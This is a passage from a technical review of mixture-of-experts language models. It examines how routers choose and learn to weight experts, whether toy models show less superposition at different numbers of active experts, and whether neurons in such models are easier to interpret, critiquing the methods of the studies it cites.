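Part of this still holds at larger k. A feature on its own goes to the same experts at any strength, because making it stronger doesn't change how the experts rank. But k experts now share it, and we can infer less about where combinations go from where single features go. With k = 1, an expert that occupies two features receives every input made up of just those two. With k = 2, P occupies features that point at 110 and 250 degrees, yet an input with equal amounts of both goes to Q and R. Labeling P "the expert for these two features" would be correct for either feature alone but wrong when they occur together.

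Even at k = 1, an exclusive owner does not receive every token that contains its feature. If an input combines a feature at 0 degrees with one twice as strong at 120 degrees, the router sends the input to Q because of the stronger feature.

If the router adds a bias to each expert's score, a feature's strength can affect which expert is chosen. Suppose k = 1 and P has a bias of 0.5. For a feature of strength s that points along Q's router vector, Q scores s and P scores 0.5 − 0.5s. Q wins only if s is above one third, so the token goes to P when the feature is weaker than that. Most language models rescale each token's vector to a roughly standard length before routing, which limits such effects. *TWIN-MoE* (2026) shows that a bias of minus half the squared length of each router vector makes the router pick the expert whose vector is nearest to the token. With biases, the regions for k =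 1 are still convex but need not be cones, and the regions for k = 2 can still have dents, because averaging two inputs still averages their scores.

Some models, including DeepSeek-V3, balance load by giving each expert a bias. Training raises the bias of an expert that receives too few tokens and lowers the bias of one that receives too many. In the version used in *Routers Learn the Geometry of Their Experts* (Ahrac, Hochwald and Geva, 2026), the bias affects which experts the router selects but not their gating weights. With these biases, an expert's region depends partly on how common its tokens are, so a description based only on meaning won't fully explain the region's boundaries.

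### What the router learns from one token

Training adjusts the router based on how a small change in each score would affect the loss. A small change usually leaves the same experts selected, so the selection itself provides no training signal. As *ProbMoE* (2026) explains, standard training therefore trains the router only through the gating weights of the selected experts.

The usefulness of expert i on a token, u_i, is how fast the loss would fall if the layer added slightly more of that expert's output, E_i(x). This gives u_i = −(∂L/∂y) · E_i(x), where L is the loss and y is the layer's output. The push on a score is the rate at which the loss falls as that score rises.

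With k = 1 and renormalised weights, every push is zero, because the weight is always one. Without renormalisation the router does get a signal, which *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* (2026) derives. In the earlier four-expert example, where C has a probability of 0.50, A 0.30, D 0.15 and B 0.05, the pushes are:

- C: 0.50 × (1 − 0.50) × u_C = 0.25 u_C
- A: −0.50 × 0.30 × u_C = −0.15 u_C
- D: −0.50 × 0.15 × u_C = −0.075 u_C
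- B: −0.50 × 0.05 × u_C = −0.025 u_C

The router learns whether giving C more weight would help, but not whether A would have been better, because the layer never computed A's output. If C was useful, A's score falls no matter how well A would have done.

With k = 2 and renormalised weights of 0.625 for C and 0.375 for A, the push on C's score is

0.625 × 0.375 × (u_C − u_A) = 0.234 (u_C − u_A)

The push on A's score is equal and opposite, and B and D get none. The router now learns by comparing the selected experts. For larger k, the push on each selected expert's score is g_i times the difference between that expert's usefulness and the weighted average usefulness of the selected set. *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* (2022) describes this kind of comparison as the intuition behind the early conjecture that k had to exceed one. A k = 1 router can learn without such comparisons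 by using different information.

A pure comparison changes neither score if C and A are equally harmful, even if B would have helped. The same happens at the start of "upcycling", in which designers turn a trained dense model into a mixture of experts by copying its feed-forward block into every expert. *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a version that renormalises the weights so that the new model initially matches the old one. Identical experts are equally useful, so the prediction loss can't train the router until the copies diverge.

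The comparison also weakens when one expert takes nearly all the weight. The factor in front of the difference is 0.25 when two experts have equal weight, but only 0.01 when their weights are 0.99 and 0.01. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* measured an average leading weight of 0.71 in a router that combined two small fine-tuned add-ons to a language model. At that weight the factor is 0.21, so the comparison still gives a substantial signal.

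In models such as OLMoE, which select several experts without renormalising the routing weights, the router learns both how to weight the selected experts relative to each other and how strongly the layer should use them overall.

Designers can also replace the missing gradient. *Learning to Select, Not Relearn* gives the single selected expert a weight of one when computing the output, but computes the router's update as if the weight were the softmax probability. In a three-billion-parameter model, this k = 1 router averaged 72.1 on five tasks, against 70.8 for a k = 2 baseline with renormalised weights. The baseline also retrained its experts, so the scores don't isolate the effect of k, but they show that a router with a constant weight can learn. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a similar substitute for larger k that sends a training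 signal to the routing weights of all experts, including unselected ones.

### Routers and experts train on the same tokens

The same token also changes the experts, and Ahrac and colleagues found a simple link between the two updates. When expert i processes x, the gradients are:

gradient for the router vector of expert i = γ · x

gradient for the input weights of one neuron in expert i = δ · x

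Here γ and δ are scalars that depend on the error, the gating weight and other quantities. Both gradients are multiples of the token's vector, so the router vector and the neurons' input weights build up as weighted sums of many of the same tokens. If the two sums become similar, a token with a high router score should also produce strong responses inside the expert.

Ahrac and colleagues tested this by training a model with about one billion parameters from scratch, with k = 6, N = 64 and two shared experts. They used only biases to balance the experts. The correlation between router score and average neuron activation rose early in training and then partly declined. After the start of training, the correlation stayed higher for selected experts than for unselected ones, and higher than when the researchers shuffled the router vectors among the experts.

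In OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selected experts with higher scores also tended to respond more strongly. The evidence that selected experts respond more strongly than unselected ones is weaker. Each expert in these models has two input matrices, called gate and up. In all 16 layers of OLMoE, both matrices responded more strongly in selected experts. In Qwen3 the difference was clear only for the gate matrix, and in DeepSeek only for the up matrix. The mathematics allows such exceptions because the usual training algorithm, AdamW, rescales each coordinate of an update separately and so changes the update's direction.

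A load-balancing penalty weakens the link further, because it gives every router vector a gradient along every token, including tokens the router didn't send to that vector's expert. Ahrac and colleagues trained a second copy of their model with such a penalty. In the three layers they examined, the average cosine similarity between router vectors was 0.57 to 0.63 in this copy and 0.13 to 0.32 in the copy balanced by biases. The second copy also had another penalty on the router, so load balancing may not explain the whole difference.

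They also built a router with no trained weights, which represents each expert by a running average of the tokens it has received. Perplexity was only 2.6% higher than with the learned router, so such averages capture much of the information needed for routing. But a router vector is not necessarily a typical token for its expert. With k = 1 and no biases, the average of an expert's tokens must lie inside its region because the region is convex, but with k = 2 it may lie outside. For example, if P received only inputs near 110 and 250 degrees in equal numbers, the router would never send their average to P.

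Experts that often run together need not grow alike, even though each token contributes to the updates of all its selected experts (six when k = 6). With renormalised weights, the gradients on the selected experts' router scores sum to zero, so the same token moves some router vectors towards its input x and others away from it. With k = 2, the two movements are exactly opposite before any rescaling by AdamW. An expert's partners also change from token to token. *OLMoE* (2024), the paper that introduced the model, found few pairs of experts in the same layer that were strongly co-activated.

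Measurements of trained weights support this. *Shape Mutating Expert Compression* (2026) tested whether pairs of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that run together more often have more similar weights. The correlation was between 0.08 and 0.21 for the gate matrix and close to zero for the up and output matrices. Experts that run together respond to slightly similar inputs but do not compute similar things.

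### Who gets credit for a sum?

Every selected expert trains on the error of the combined output. Suppose one output coordinate should be 2, experts A and C each have a weight of one half, and C outputs 6. As long as C's output stays at 6, training pushes A's output towards −2, because half of 6 plus half of −2 is 2. Examined alone, A would seem to move the output away from the correct value, but it is correcting C's error. If A were paired with an expert that outputs 2, training would push A's output towards 2 instead. Frequent changes in pairing therefore make it harder, but not impossible, for A to specialise in correcting C.

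The combined output also doesn't determine how much each expert contributed. In the four-expert example with k = 2, C contributes (1.25, 0) and A contributes (0, 1.5), for a total of (1.25, 1.5). The total would be the same if C contributed all of it and A nothing, or if C contributed (1.25, −1.5) and A contributed (0, 3). Researchers can measure each expert's contribution in a trained model, but a different model could compute exactly the same outputs with different contributions, so the measurement describes that model's weights, not the task.

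Measuring the contributions also doesn't determine how much of a prediction to attribute to each expert. Suppose a prediction holds as long as one coordinate stays above 1, and experts A and C each add 1.2 to it. Removing either expert alone leaves the prediction unchanged, so a test that removes one at a time attributes the prediction to neither. If each adds 0.6 instead, removing either one changes the prediction, and the same test attributes it fully to each.

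A shared expert makes the division of work between shared and routed experts ambiguous even at k = 1. If the routing weights are renormalised to sum to 1, adding the same vector to every routed expert's output and subtracting it from the shared expert's output leaves the total unchanged on every token.

Large-scale cancellation seems to be rare. *BASE* (2026) measured the angles between the outputs of experts selected for the same token in three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The mean absolute cosine similarity was between 0.040 and 0.045, where 0 means a right angle and 1 means the same or opposite directions. Most pairs therefore neither duplicate nor cancel each other. One expert could still correct another in the few directions that matter for a particular prediction, since this would barely change the similarity between their full outputs.

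There is also evidence that different sets of experts can produce nearly the same sum. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) studied models whose routing had changed after merging. It compared the outputs of the original and new selections, using the same token vector and the same experts. The two sums had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to 0.98 across six settings, although the replaced experts were very unlike their replacements. Much of this agreement came from experts shared by both selections, since random selections with the same overlap and weights scored only 0.11 to 0.15 lower. The remaining agreement suggests that dissimilar experts can partly substitute for one another within a set, so the experts that ran on a token may not be the only ones that could have produced its output.

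## What do toy models show about superposition, and do the results extend beyond k = 1?

In toy models with k = 1, experts store features with less superposition than a comparable dense network. There is little evidence for larger k. One comparison includes models with k = 2 and k = 5, but the models also differ in the number and width of their experts. Simple calculations suggest that a larger k would bring a new disadvantage and a new advantage.

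Elhage and colleagues argued that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition than dense ones, because superposition exploits the gap between how rarely features occur and how often neurons run, and "MoE eats that same gap". Their support for this was preliminary. They compared ways of storing features by how much each reduced the loss relative to how often it activated neurons. On that measure, superposition approached dedicated dimensions but did not beat them. They did not train a mixture of experts, but Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson followed up in 2025 by training one in an adapted version of the same toy model.

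### The model and its measures

The original toy model is an autoencoder that compresses n features into m dimensions and then tries to recover them. Each feature x_i is present with probability q, in which case its value is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise it is zero. The model computes

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

loss = Σ I_i (x_i − x′_i)²

where I_i is the importance of feature i. Column W_i of the matrix is the direction in which the model stores feature i. Its length is close to one if the model stores the feature and close to zero if it drops it. The ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias b can also remove small amounts of positive interference.

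In the mixture-of-experts version, each expert e has its own matrix W⁽ᵉ⁾, and a linear router chooses experts based on x. A feature then interferes only with other features in the same expert. Chaudhari and colleagues used no load-balancing penalty.

Two measures describe how tightly a model packs its features. Features per dimension is the sum of the squared lengths of all the columns, divided by m. Feature dimensionality describes a single feature:

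D_i = ‖W_i‖² / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)²

Here Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature with a dimension to itself has D_i = 1. Two equal-length features pointing in opposite directions each have D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a regular pentagon, the squared overlaps sum to 2.5, so each of the five features has D_i = 2/5.

Neither measure shows whether individual neurons are monosemantic. The hidden layer h has no activation function, so rotating all its directions by the same matrix R leaves the output unchanged, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW. A feature with D_i = 1 could therefore lie along one neuron or be spread over many.

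To compute features per dimension for a mixture of experts, Chaudhari and colleagues weight each expert by its usage and include a factor of 1/k, so the effect of changing k depends on how usage is defined. If usage means the fraction of inputs on which an expert runs, usages sum to k and the factor turns the result into an ordinary average. If usages are shares that sum to one, the factor alone lowers the score as k increases. For example, when every expert has two features per dimension and k = 2, the first definition gives a score of 2 and the second gives 1. Their published usage figures, about 10% for each of ten experts, fit either definition because they come from models with k = 1. Scores for different values of k are comparable only if usage means the fraction of inputs on which an expert runs.

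### One dense model and three mixtures

The only experiment with k above one used 100 equally important features and four models. Each model had 20 hidden dimensions in total.

| Model | k | N | Expert width | Active capacity | Routing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | – | – | – | 20 | – |
| 4 experts | 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 25% |
| 10 experts | 2 | 10 | 2 | 4 | 20% |
| 20 experts | 5 | 20 | 1 | 5 | 25% |

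Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that mixtures of experts consistently have less superposition than dense networks. But the dense model's loss, averaged over five runs, was lower than that of all three mixtures at every feature density they tried. The gap in loss narrowed as the number of experts rose.

The dense model's advantage is unsurprising, since it uses all 20 dimensions on every input and the mixtures use four or five. But it complicates the result on superposition, because a model can lower its features per dimension either by storing the same features more cleanly or by storing fewer of them. Elhage and colleagues note that a simple penalty on hidden activations removes superposition from their toy model but raises its loss, because the model stops representing its less important features. A fairer test would compare superposition between models with equal loss. Without that comparison,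 the suggestion that sparser routing could improve interpretability "without sacrificing performance" goes beyond what these results show.

The comparison also doesn't isolate k. It is cleaner than most, because the models with 4 and 20 experts have the same active capacity, total capacity and routing ratio. But going from 4 to 20 splits each expert into five as well as activating five times as many, which leaves each expert with a single dimension. One dimension can hold one feature cleanly or two in opposite directions. If it holds three, at least two must point the same way, and no decoder can separate them. Expert width therefore limits which arrangements are possible, whatever the value of k.

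The router also matters more here than in a language model. All three mixtures have 2,000 weights in their expert matrices, but the router has 400 weights in the first, 1,000 in the second and 2,000 in the third. Some of the improvement in loss with more experts could therefore come from the larger router.

### Why the sharp transitions disappear

Elhage and colleagues found that dense toy models switch abruptly between dropping a feature, storing it in superposition and giving it a dimension of its own. Their phase diagrams show the outcome for each combination of feature density and importance. In the smallest case, the model has two features and only one dimension in which to store them.

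A short calculation shows why a model might switch between dropping a feature and using superposition. Suppose two features are equally important and each is present with probability q. If the model stores only the first feature and always outputs the average value of the second, the expected loss is q/3 − q²/4. If it stores them in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and the expected loss is q²/3. When each feature is present 5% of the time, the expected loss is 0.016 with one feature dropped and 0.0008 with superposition. When both are always present, the losses are 0.083 and 0.333. Superposition gives the lower loss when q is below 4/7. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) proves upper and lower bounds on the loss of dense models of this kind, which are tight when features are very rare.

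Chaudhari and colleagues drew similar diagrams for mixtures of experts, all with k = 1. Changing the density or importance of features no longer caused abrupt transitions. Even with two experts, the diagrams looked very different from those for dense models, and the researchers warn against thinking of a mixture as a collection of dense models.

The two-feature example suggests why. Suppose each feature has its own expert of width one, and the router chooses the first expert when x₁ > x₂ and the second otherwise. The layer recovers the larger value and loses only the smaller, so its expected loss is q²/6, half the loss of superposition in the dense model. If each expert also outputs a suitable constant for the feature it doesn't store, this arrangement beats both dense strategies at every density, so switching to either one as features become rarer would not reduce the loss. This derivation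 covers only one small case and does not come from the paper, and the mixture has twice the total capacity of the dense model.

Training does not always find such an arrangement. Chaudhari and colleagues trained the same model, with two features and three experts of width one, three times from different initial weights. In one run, the model sent every input to a single expert and reached a loss of 0.08. In another, it sent a small share of inputs to a second expert and reached 0.04. In the third, it reached 0.025 by using one expert when only the first feature was present, another when only the second was present, and the remaining expert when both were. In tests with two to seven experts, models that spread inputs over more experts tended to have lower losses.

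Increasing the number of experts lowered the average loss but made the results vary more between neighbouring points of the diagram, even though each point showed the best of ten trained models. This noise could blur a sharp boundary, which is a reason for caution about the missing transitions. Short training can also give misleading results. When *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the dense experiments, some models seemed to use superposition after 1,500 training steps, although they had room for every feature. After 8,000 steps, every feature had its own dimension.

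Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that the routing ratio describes mixtures of experts better than feature density or importance. But when k = 1 the ratio is 1/N, so these diagrams can't show whether an effect comes from the ratio or from the number of experts. Adding experts of the same width also raises the total capacity. Whether k and N could rise together without affecting superposition remains untested here, because the one experiment that roughly raises them together also makes the experts narrower.

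### Which features does an expert store cleanly?

Another set of experiments, again with k = 1, tested whether an expert stores the features that the router sends to it. Chaudhari and colleagues controlled the starting point by choosing the initial router vectors. With 20 features of steadily declining importance and four experts of width five, they tried three arrangements:

- When each expert initially received one of the four most important features, it ended up storing that feature cleanly and no others.
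- When the first expert initially received the five most important features, it stored four of them cleanly. The other experts, which started with less important features, stored none of theirs cleanly.
- When each expert initially received five random features, it stored only the most important of them cleanly.

These experiments are better evidence than a correlation, because changing the initial routing changed what the experts learned. However, each feature was present on 90% of inputs. Dense toy models also store only the most important features when features are this common, so the setting does little to encourage superposition. When all features were equally important, every expert stored its features in superposition, but the features initially routed to it had about one standard deviation less interference than its average feature.

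A larger test used 100 features and ten experts of width ten in each model. Chaudhari and colleagues trained 100 models from random router weights and 100 in which each expert initially received a chosen set of features. This gave 1,000 experts of each kind. The table groups the experts by how many features they stored cleanly and shows how often the router selected them when those features were present.

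| Clean features in the expert | Experts, random start | Usage, feature present | Usage, feature alone | Experts, chosen start | Usage, feature present | Usage, feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 461 | – | – | 335 | – | – |
| 1 | 387 | 17.9% | 67.2% | 382 | 23.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 138 | 30.3% | 95.7% | 227 | 46.6% | 100% |
| 3 | 13 | 40.2% | 100% | 47 | 62.0% | 100% |
| 4 | 1 | 14.7% | 100% | 8 | 70.3% | 100% |
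| 5 | 0 | – | – | 1 | 74.8% | 100% |

Average usage is about 10%, so the router favours experts that store a feature cleanly. With k = 1 and no biases, a feature that appears alone always goes to the same expert. The 67.2% therefore means about two thirds of the experts with one clean feature received that feature when it appeared alone. The 100% figures for the chosen initialisation may partly reflect routers that barely moved during training. If the layer renormalises its weights, a k = 1 router gets no training signal.

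The same counts show that superposition remains. From a random start, the average ten-dimensional expert stored 0.7 features cleanly, and nearly half the experts stored none. From a chosen start, the average was 1.0. Each model had 100 dimensions in total for its 100 features, so a shortage of total capacity cannot explain the superposition. An input usually contains several features, and with k = 1 a single expert has to reconstruct all of them.

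### The price of avoiding superposition with one expert

Chaudhari and colleagues give a construction that avoids superposition. If no input contains more features than one expert has dimensions, the designer can build an expert for every possible combination of features, with each expert storing its features at right angles. The router sends each input to the matching expert, which reconstructs it perfectly.

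A linear router is enough for this. If each expert's router vector has ones for the features that expert stores and zeros elsewhere, the expert's score is the sum of the values of those features. The highest score then always goes to an expert that stores every feature present. Ties for the highest score do no harm because every tied expert stores all the features present.

With 100 features and experts of width five, the layer needs C(100, 5) = 75,287,520 experts, one for each combination of five features. No smaller set would work for all inputs, because any missing combination would have to go to an expert that lacks at least one of its features. The construction shows that routing can in principle replace superposition, but at k = 1 it does so by copying each feature into many experts, about 3.8 million in this example.

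A larger k could remove most of the copies. With k = 5 and experts of width one, 100 experts would be enough, one for each feature. The router would select the experts for the features present, and each expert would reconstruct its own feature. But a layer that renormalises its gating weights averages the experts' outputs instead of adding them, which causes a problem that doesn't arise at k = 1.

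### What averaging does to a feature

The following is a derivation, not an experimental finding. Suppose k = 2, the gating weights g_A and g_B sum to one, and an input contains only feature i. Let a and b be the squared lengths of that feature's column in experts A and B. Ignoring biases, the layer reconstructs the feature at

(g_A · a + g_B · b) × its true value

With k = 1, the gating weight is one, so an expert reconstructs a feature perfectly when the feature's vector has a squared length of one. With two equally weighted experts, A and B, a feature that only A stores comes out at half strength. To restore it to full strength, either A has to double the squared length or B has to store the feature too.

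| How the experts store the feature | Strength if A's weight is 0.5 | If it is 0.625 | If it is 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A, squared length 1 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.375 |
| Only A, squared length 2 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| Both, squared length 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the feature is present, reconstructing it at half strength gives an average squared error of 1/12, compared with 1/3 for dropping it. Doubling the squared length removes the remaining error, but only if the weights are equal. If both experts store the feature, the reconstruction is correct for any weights. Training therefore favors duplicating features when the gating weights vary a lot. The model could also learn to give nearly all the weight to the expert that stores the feature, but then it would behave much like a model with k = 1.

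Two experts of width five can store ten different features at right angles, but only five if they duplicate each other's features. The remaining features must then go into other experts, share dimensions or disappear. Averaging also reduces the error from superposition when two experts arrange the same features differently. If another feature causes an error of 0.4 in one expert's output and none in the other's, the averaged output has an error of 0.2. Its squared error is 0.04, compared with an average of 0.08 for the two experts separately. Duplication and averaging could both increase superposition at larger k, although no one appears to have measured either effect in a toy model.

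The design with 100 experts and k = 5 can avoid these problems because its router can keep the weights almost equal. Shrinking all the router vectors by the same large factor brings the experts' scores close together without changing their ranking, so each selected expert gets a weight of about 1/5. Giving each feature vector a squared length of five then restores every feature to full strength. So 100 experts of width one with k = 5 can in principle do what would require 75 million experts of greater width with k = 1. The 20-expert model in the experiment could not have learned this solution, because it had only 20 dimensions for 100 features.

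This design also exposes a weakness in features per dimension. Each expert stores one feature in one dimension, but the metric counts five because the feature's squared length is five. Multiplying the score by 1/k would correct it here, but would understate superposition in a model that duplicates features at ordinary length. Feature dimensionality avoids the problem because scaling all of an expert's columns equally leaves D_i unchanged.

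The same pressure exists in language models but is weaker, because the toy model uses one matrix for both encoding and decoding, whereas a real expert has separate input and output weights and can learn to produce larger outputs. Varying gating weights would still change a feature's strength from token to token, and in models that don't renormalise, this can happen even at k = 1. *Beyond Geometric Complementarity* found that the subspaces of different experts overlap substantially in six mixture-of-experts architectures, which is compatible with duplication but doesn't show that experts store the same features. *BASE* found that the outputs of experts selected for the same token are nearly orthogonal, which suggests that wholesale duplication is rare, though two experts could still share a few features without making their full outputs similar.

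### Related evidence with more active experts

No one appears to have directly replicated the phase diagrams or the initialisation tests with k above one. The closest experiments concern sparse autoencoders that are themselves mixtures of experts. Tegmark and Schroeder de Witt (2024) helped introduce the switch sparse autoencoder, which saves computation by routing each activation vector to one of several smaller autoencoders. This design has the same difficulty as the construction above, since a single expert must have an entry for every feature in the vector it receives.

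Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Redundancy*, tested whether activating several of these experts would help. They trained the autoencoders on activations from the eighth layer of GPT-2, a dense language model. Their main comparison included the following designs, all with 24,576 hidden entries:

| k | N | Expert width | Active capacity | Routing ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 768 | 768 | 3.1% |
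| 2 | 64 | 384 | 768 | 3.1% |
| 4 | 128 | 192 | 768 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 256 | 96 | 768 | 3.1% |

The designs with k above one reconstructed the activations more accurately and scored higher on an automated interpretability test, in which a language model writes and scores a description of each feature. But these designs also used feature scaling, which exaggerates the differences between features within an expert, so a separate analysis without it is more informative about k. In that analysis, Xu and colleagues counted a feature as redundant if its direction had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with that of any other feature. Redundancy was high at k = 1 and much lower at every larger k they tested.

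Most of the benefit came from the second active expert. In tests with up to 16 active experts, reconstruction errors were similar for most values of k above one, and k = 16 did worse in some settings. These results suggest that, at least in sparse autoencoders, the copying that k = 1 requires is a bigger problem than any copying that averaging encourages. However, redundancy differs from superposition, since a dictionary with no near-duplicates can still contain many overlapping directions. These experts also reconstruct the activations of a dense model rather than performing a language model's computation.

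Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) moved from toy models to small language models in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*. They trained a dense model and a mixture of experts, each with five layers and the same number of active parameters, on about a billion tokens. They then trained a crosscoder on the outputs of the third layer. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that gives every feature one direction in each model, and comparing the lengths of the two directions shows whether the feature belongs mainly to one model. The crosscoder found 910 features specific to the mixture of experts, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 18,940 shared ones.

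They interpret this as a sign that the mixture of experts learned fewer but more specialised features. The evidence for specialisation is weak, because the features specific to the mixture were active more often than the shared ones, and one would expect specialised features to be active less often. Some supposedly shared features also pointed in opposite directions in the two models, which casts doubt on how the features were sorted into shared and specific. They don't report k, so we can't tell from this result whether the number of active experts makes a difference. Herbst and colleagues provide more direct evidence on language models by probing neurons within experts.

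Theory offers one result that does depend on k. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, ask how accurately one can recover the individual experts from examples of a layer's inputs and outputs. Let Δ be the smallest average difference between any two experts' functions, and let T be the number of examples. For k of at least two, their bound on the error is proportional to

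Δ^−(2k−2) × √(log T / T)

The bound applies to inputs in routing regions that are common enough, provided the differences between experts there meet further conditions. Halving Δ makes the bound 4 times larger at k = 2 and 16,384 times larger at k = 8. At k = 1, the factor involving Δ disappears because only one expert produces each output, so there are no expert contributions to separate. Even then, the bound covers each expert only on the inputs routed to it.

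These are upper bounds, so the true difficulty may grow more slowly with k. Nguyen and colleagues also assume that each observed output comes from one active expert, chosen at random according to the gating weights, with noise added, whereas a language model's layer adds the experts' outputs together. Researchers with access to a trained model can also read each expert's output directly instead of inferring it. The result is more relevant to training, because the data may only weakly determine how the experts divide the work if they are similar and k is large.

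## Are neurons in sparsely routed language models easier to interpret?

Herbst and colleagues compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones and found that, on a standard test, the best neurons in the mixture-of-experts models detect concepts more cleanly than the best neurons in the dense models. The advantage is larger at lower routing ratios. These results are not a reason to prefer a small k, because the model with the highest routing ratio and the weakest scores activates only two experts per token, while one of the cleanest activates eight. Some of the advantage may come from how the test chooses neurons and tokens.

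### How sparse probing works

To build a sparse probe for a concept, such as "this token is a LaTeX superscript", researchers record every neuron's activation on tokens with and without the concept, and keep the s neurons whose average activations differ most between the two groups. They then train a classifier on only those s neurons. If the classifier is accurate only when s is large, such as 32, the concept is spread over many neurons.

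Herbst and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged tokens that really have the concept, and recall is the share of tokens with the concept that the probe flags. The score is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They tested 58 concepts: 16 parts of speech, 12 elements of LaTeX documents, 20 elements of computer code and 10 surface properties of text, such as containing a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of which were examples of it. For values of s from 1 to 64, they trained each probe on 75% of its tokens and scored it on the rest.

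In the mixture-of-experts models, they probed each expert using only the tokens that the router had sent to it. They trained a probe in every layer, and in every expert of every routed layer, and reported the best result for each concept and each s. At s = 1, a model's main result therefore depends on at most 58 neurons, one per concept. Qwen3-30B-A3B has about 4.7 million neurons in its experts, so these scores measure how well its best neurons match the chosen concepts and are weak evidence about a typical neuron.

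### The gap to dense models

Herbst and colleagues paired each mixture-of-experts model with a dense model that had a similar number of active parameters, from the same family where they could. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-1B, Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-4B, GLM-4.7-Flash with Llama-3.2-3B, and Mixtral with Pythia-12B. The mixture-of-experts model scored higher in every pair, and the gap was widest at s = 1, where its best neurons were often close to perfect. It also scored higher on nearly every concept, and its scores varied less from concept to concept.

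Herbst and colleagues plot the average scores on an axis from 0.80 to 1.00, so even in dense models the best single neuron was usually a fair detector of the concept.

Herbst and colleagues also tested whether the gap comes from a mixture of experts having more total parameters. They compared OLMoE with OLMo-7B, a dense model with about as many total parameters and seven times as many active ones. OLMoE still scored clearly higher, which they take as strong evidence that sparse routing matters more than capacity.

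But models with the same total number of parameters can have different numbers of neurons. OLMoE has 64 experts of 1,024 neurons in each of 16 layers, or about 1.05 million neurons. OLMo-7B has 11,008 neurons in each of 32 layers, or about 350,000. The search for a neuron that fits a concept therefore had about three times as many candidates in OLMoE. The two models also differ in their training data, so the comparison makes the simplest version of the capacity explanation less likely but does not rule out other versions.

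### What the trend says about k

The table lists the six mixture-of-experts models from highest to lowest routing ratio. N excludes shared experts (ERNIE has two and GLM has one). The last column is N times the number of layers.

| Model | k | N | Routing ratio | Expert width | Experts searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 8 | 25% | 14,336 | 256 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 | 32 | 12.5% | 2,880 | 768 |
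| OLMoE-1B-7B | 8 | 64 | 12.5% | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 6 | 64 | 9.4% | 1,536 | about 1,800 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 4 | 64 | 6.25% | 1,536 | about 3,000 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 | 128 | 6.25% | 768 | 6,144 |

Herbst and colleagues found that scores rose as the routing ratio fell, in line with the toy models trained by Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson. Mixtral scored higher than its dense partner but noticeably lower than Qwen3. Mixtral activates two experts per token and Qwen3 activates eight, so Mixtral should have scored higher than Qwen3 if a small k made neurons easier to interpret.

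They nevertheless credit the benefit partly to a trend towards "fewer active experts per token". Their results don't support that part of the claim. Between Mixtral and Qwen3, the ratio k/N fell because N rose sixteenfold while k rose only fourfold. None of the six models has k = 1, so the study cannot show whether a single active expert would be better still.

The trend also can't show that the routing ratio is the cause, because the models differ in other ways. Mixtral's experts are almost 19 times as wide as Qwen3's, and different companies trained the two models on different data. Herbst and colleagues also ran Mixtral with its weights rounded to 8 bits, but used 16 bits for the other models.

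Two pairs of models in the table come closer to isolating k. OLMoE and gpt-oss-20b both have a ratio of 12.5%, with k = 8 and k = 4 respectively. Qwen3 and GLM both have a ratio of 6.25%, also with k = 8 and k = 4. Herbst and colleagues draw one line for each ratio, which combines the two models in each pair. Even separate lines would not isolate the effect of k, because in both pairs the model with the larger k also has twice as many experts, and much narrower ones.

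### Does the method favour models with many experts?

Searching through more experts raises the best score even if all the experts are equally good. Suppose every probe in three of these models would classify 90% of tokens correctly in the long run. A dense layer is tested on 1,250 of the original 5,000 tokens. With even routing, an expert in Mixtral is tested on about 312 of those, and an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B on about 78. Scores based on fewer tokens vary more by chance, so the highest score, which is the one reported, would tend to be further above 90%.

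| Model | Probes searched | Test tokens per probe | Expected best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (dense) | 36 | 1,250 | about 92% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 256 | 312 | 94–95% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6,144 | 78 | almost 100% |

Chance alone therefore produces the same ordering as the published results. This illustration uses made-up accuracies and assumes that the researchers chose the best expert by the same test scores they report. They describe a training set and a test set but no separate set for choosing the expert. The calculation also assumes independent errors and no minimum number of tokens per expert. The true bias is probably smaller, because a neuron that really detects a concept 99% of the time has little room to improve by luck.

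Filtering by the router could also raise scores by upsetting the balance of tokens. Herbst and colleagues balanced each concept's tokens before filtering, but a router may send an expert mostly tokens that have the concept. If a share p of an expert's tokens have it, a probe that flags every token has a recall of 1 and a precision of p, so its F1 score is 2p / (1 + p). That is 0.67 when p is 0.5, 0.89 when p is 0.8 and 0.97 when p is 0.95. Unless the researchers rebalanced the tokens afterward, an expert could get a near-perfect score even if none of its neurons detects the concept, and a search for the best expert would tend to pick it.

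The filter can also make the task harder. Distinguishing a superscript from ordinary prose is easy, but an expert that receives only LaTeX has to distinguish superscripts from other mathematical notation. The net effect could be positive or negative, and it could differ between concepts.

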